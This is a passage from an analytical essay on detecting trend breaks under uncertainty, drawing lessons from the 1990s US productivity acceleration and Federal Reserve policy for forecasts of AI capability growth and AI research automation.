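| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Filter, on the data of the time | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Filter, on data revised to 2004 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

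When run on the data available at the time, the filter closely matches the forecasts, including their dip in 1997. It also shows that much of the jump in 2000 came from the statistical revision of late 1999, which raised the figures for several past years at once. On accurate data, the filter's estimate would have risen earlier but more slowly, because a filter with a gain of 0.115 takes almost six years to reflect half of a lasting change.

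Kahn and Rich did better by using more data series. Economic theory implies that hourly pay and consumption per hour of work share productivity's long-run trend, so they estimated one trend from all three, together with a measure of the business cycle. Their trend switches between a high-growth and a low-growth state, and the model gives the probability of each. They ran it on the data available each August. With hindsight, the model dates the return to high growth to 1997. Using only the data available at the time, the probability of high growth rose clearly in 1998 and nearly matched the hindsight estimate by 1999. An earlier version of the work, Kahn and Rich (2003), concluded that productivity data alone would not have been enough to detect the change.

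That result makes the method look slightly better than it is. Kahn and Rich designed the model after the boom, and it only had to detect a return to a growth rate that the economy had previously sustained for 25 years. AI forecasters have no earlier fast period to compare with. The model also gave a false signal in 2005, when weak pay figures pointed to a return to slow growth. The signal faded about a year later, after statisticians revised the figures upwards.

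Greenspan had a different kind of evidence in 1996. Company profits were rising, and businesses told him that computers were changing how they worked. Yet the official figures implied that service industries had gained no productivity in twenty years, which he found hard to believe. He asked two Fed economists, Carol Corrado and Larry Slifman, to examine the figures industry by industry, and they found implausible declines in parts of the service sector. Checking the measurements this way could give an answer much sooner than waiting for several more years of the same data.

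His success is weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks, because he had raised the same possibility before. In December 1992 he told the committee that the productivity trend might have risen. Productivity grew by only about 0.5% in 1993, even according to the data available in 2004, and the lasting acceleration was still some years away. Someone who suspects a break often enough will eventually be right, so false alarms matter as much as correct calls in judging a forecaster.

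### Acting before anyone can be sure

Greenspan acted on a belief that he did not expect to confirm for years. This can be reasonable, because the right moment to act depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes as well as on the probability of a break. Acting is worthwhile once that probability exceeds

cost of acting needlessly / (cost of acting needlessly + cost of missing a real break)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If missing a break is six times as bad, the threshold is one in seven, about 14%. In the example, the new score raised the forecaster's probability from 10%, below that threshold, to 15%, just above it. A single result can therefore justify a precaution even if it hardly changes anyone's beliefs.

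The forecaster should still publish 15%. Exaggerating the probability to justify the precaution would mislead readers whose potential losses are different. For example, an investor who loses as much from a needless bet as from a missed opportunity should bet only if the probability is above 50%.

If a trend has really changed, the old forecast becomes less accurate the longer a forecaster waits for proof. In the earlier power calculation, it takes about 16 months to confirm that the doubling time has fallen from seven months to four, and by then the true horizon would be 3.3 times the old forecast. The Fed's experience in the 1970s shows how much harm a long wait can do. The Council of Economic Advisers put trend productivity growth at 2.8% in 1970 and did not lower its estimate to 1.5% until 1979, according to Edge and colleagues. Kahn and Rich describe a widely held view that policymakers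 failed to notice the slowdown, so they overestimated what the economy could produce and kept interest rates too low, which contributed to double-digit inflation.

The precaution can be small. In 1996 the Fed only declined to raise its rate, then raised it by a quarter of a point in March 1997. A planner facing a possible AI speed-up can likewise start with steps that are easy to undo and pay for a better measurement in the meantime.

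### How strongly to respond

How far to go once the threshold is passed is a separate question. The economist William Brainard gave the classic answer in 1967, and Barlevy, in *Policymaking under uncertainty*, sets out the model. A policymaker wants to keep some quantity y, such as inflation, at a target of zero. A disturbance x has pushed it away, and a policy r pulls it back:

y = x − (k + ε)r + u

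Here k is the average effect of one unit of policy. The random error ε, with variance σ², makes that effect uncertain, and u covers every other unpredictable influence. The policymaker observes x and chooses r to make the average of y² as small as possible. The best choice is

r = x / (k + σ²/k)

If the policymaker knew k exactly, they would set r to x/k and cancel the disturbance completely. If k has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the best response is 80% of that, because a larger r makes the outcome more variable when k is uncertain. Uncertainty about u doesn't change the best response, since the policymaker can't affect u.

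In Brainard's model the policymaker sees the disturbance exactly, which is never true of an AI capability trend. In 2003 Athanasios Orphanides showed that the best interest-rate rule for noisy real-time figures responds less than the rule that looks best on clean, revised data. The reductions for noisy data and for uncertain policy effects multiply. With a gain of 0.31 and Brainard's 80%, the best response to a one-doubling surprise is about a quarter of the response that would suit an exact score and a policy with known effects.

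Brainard pointed out that his result holds only for certain kinds of uncertainty. Researchers later found cases that call for a stronger response, such as when nobody knows how persistent a disturbance will be. A deviation left alone then becomes larger and less predictable, so early action reduces the spread of outcomes. A possible slope change in AI progress is a similar case, because an error in the growth rate compounds every month.

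Brainard's method also needs a probability for every scenario. *Robust control*, an approach from engineering, doesn't. It chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Barlevy shows that it doesn't always recommend bolder action than Brainard's method. Both recommend a muted response in Brainard's setting and a strong one in other settings. Critics object that a policy designed around the worst case may do badly in most others. The recommended policy also depends on which scenarios the policymaker includes, and with AI that choice would settle most of the disagreement before the method is applied.

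Central bankers have mostly mixed the two approaches. Kohn (2006), then vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, generally favoured gradualism but thought that policymakers may sometimes need to guard against especially harmful risks. Daly (2023) summarises similar advice from Ben Bernanke, who recommended decisive action when a risk is imminent and gradual action when the outlook is unclear. A suspected AI speed-up can pose an imminent risk while the outlook is unclear, and the advice does not rank the two responses for that case.

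Another option is to decide on the response in advance. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed such a rule in 2019 to trigger automatic payments to households in a recession. It signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above its lowest three-month average of the past year. Averaging keeps one odd month from triggering the rule, and the fixed threshold means officials don't have to debate whether to act. The rule can still be wrong, as when the July 2024 figures triggered it but the American economy kept growing.

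A similar rule for a capability trend might raise an alarm when the last three frontier results average half a doubling above the old line. If the line is known exactly and each result has an error of half a doubling, a steady trend would trigger this rule in about 4% of checks, compared with 16% for a rule that uses only the latest result. A single chance result a full doubling above the line would not trigger it by itself. A fall in the doubling time from seven months to four would typically trigger it at the third quarterly model. The rule doesn't distinguish a level shift from a slope change, so it can start a review but can't supply the new forecast.

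### What AI forecasters assumed

Forecasters who revise their numbers after a surprising result seldom say which explanation they have adopted, but readers can often work it out. Cotra's January forecast had a median horizon of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. If that forecast was lognormal, she gave less than a 1% chance to a horizon above 100 hours, the outcome she expected in her next forecast.

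The table shows which assumptions could produce such a number, starting from METR's published figure of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in early February.

| Assumption | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| The score was an outlier, and the old trend continues | just under 20 h |
| Level shift, then a doubling every seven months | 35 h |
| Level shift, then a doubling every four months | 78 h |
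| Level shift, then a doubling every three and a half months | 100 h |

Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally, but her new forecast in effect assumed both that they were roughly right and that progress had sped up beyond the four-month pace. METR's November figures, about 40 hours and a doubling every 3.6 months, support only the second assumption. Projected back to early February at that pace, 40 hours becomes just under seven. This is close to the seven to seven and a half hours that Barry got for Opus 4.6 when he left out public tasks or corrected for errors in the human times. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between, but it suggests that Cotra started from too high a level.

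In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra also argues that the measure itself might speed up, because a month-long software project is easier to split among several workers than a one-hour bug fix. An agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might then manage much longer projects by dividing them up. A METR colleague had suggested measuring tasks by how long a large team, rather than one person, would need. On that view, the one-person horizon could start to grow faster than exponentially without any change in the pace of underlying ability. Cotra barely changed her January forecast of a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year. Other forecasters persuaded her that this was a bit high, but after Opus 4.6 she thought it about right again.

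In a Redwood Research forecast, the author's median wait for an AI that could automate coding would fall from four years to about 1.3 if the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported from Claude Mythos Preview were real. Almost all of this change would come from raising the estimate of AI's current level, and very little from expecting faster progress afterwards. The author did not make this revision because their best guess for the real gain was about 1.55 times.

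The AI Futures Project, a group that models when AI will automate AI research, took a position between the old seven-month doubling time and the recent four-month one. Soon after its model came out in December 2025, one of its forecasters gave a median of 5.5 months for the present doubling time. A critic had argued that the recent acceleration was temporary, because companies were rapidly scaling up new training methods from a very small base. The forecaster replied that the uncertainty in the 5.5 months already allowed for this. In doublings a year, 5.5 months is a weighted average of the two paces, with a 36% weight on the four-month pace. That is a sensible central estimate, but it matches neither the old pace continuing nor the new one lasting. It implies 21-fold growth over two years, compared with 11-fold at the old pace and 64-fold at the new one.

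Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of giving a slope change full weight in a forecast. The AI Futures Model takes as an input how quickly AI's *research taste*, its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, improves as general capability rises. With the parameters Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project chose in August 2026, taste doubles about every 8 ECI points. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced this with the 4.6 points they measured on TasteVal since the December 2025 break, and ran 10,000 simulations.

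| Result of the AI Futures Model | Kokotajlo's parameters | With TasteVal's recent rate |
|---|---|---|
| Median arrival of superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
| Chance that better taste alone makes progress keep accelerating | 51% | 88% |

The median moves from 2030.5 to 2028.9, about 19 months earlier. This assumes that the post-break rate lasts for the whole forecast, that it holds in companies' own research, and that the parts of taste TasteVal does not test, such as choosing which problems to work on, improve just as fast. Jaffe and Sherburn call the result a naive extrapolation and do not offer it as a forecast.

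Kokotajlo's figure of 8 points per doubling was already between the old and new rates. Taste on TasteVal doubled every 15.7 points before the break, and 8 corresponds to a weight of about 40% on the newer, faster rate. Substituting the newer rate raises that weight to 100%. But the 95% interval for that rate runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points, which includes the 8 that the model already used. TasteVal's other measure, the quality of the final result, showed no significant break. These are good reasons to move the model's median somewhat earlier, but not by the full 19 months.

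A second substitution is just as sensitive to the assumed slope. Tom Cunningham and colleagues built an economic model of when AI could keep speeding up its own development without more human effort. Their estimate, which left out research taste, fell short of that threshold. Adding taste at the recent TasteVal rate raises effective computing power for experiments by 15% per ECI point, which puts most of their range of assumptions past the threshold. At the pre-break rate, the gain would be about 4%. The conclusion also requires AI to run the whole laboratory. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, the process would sustain itself only in the upper half of their range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget.
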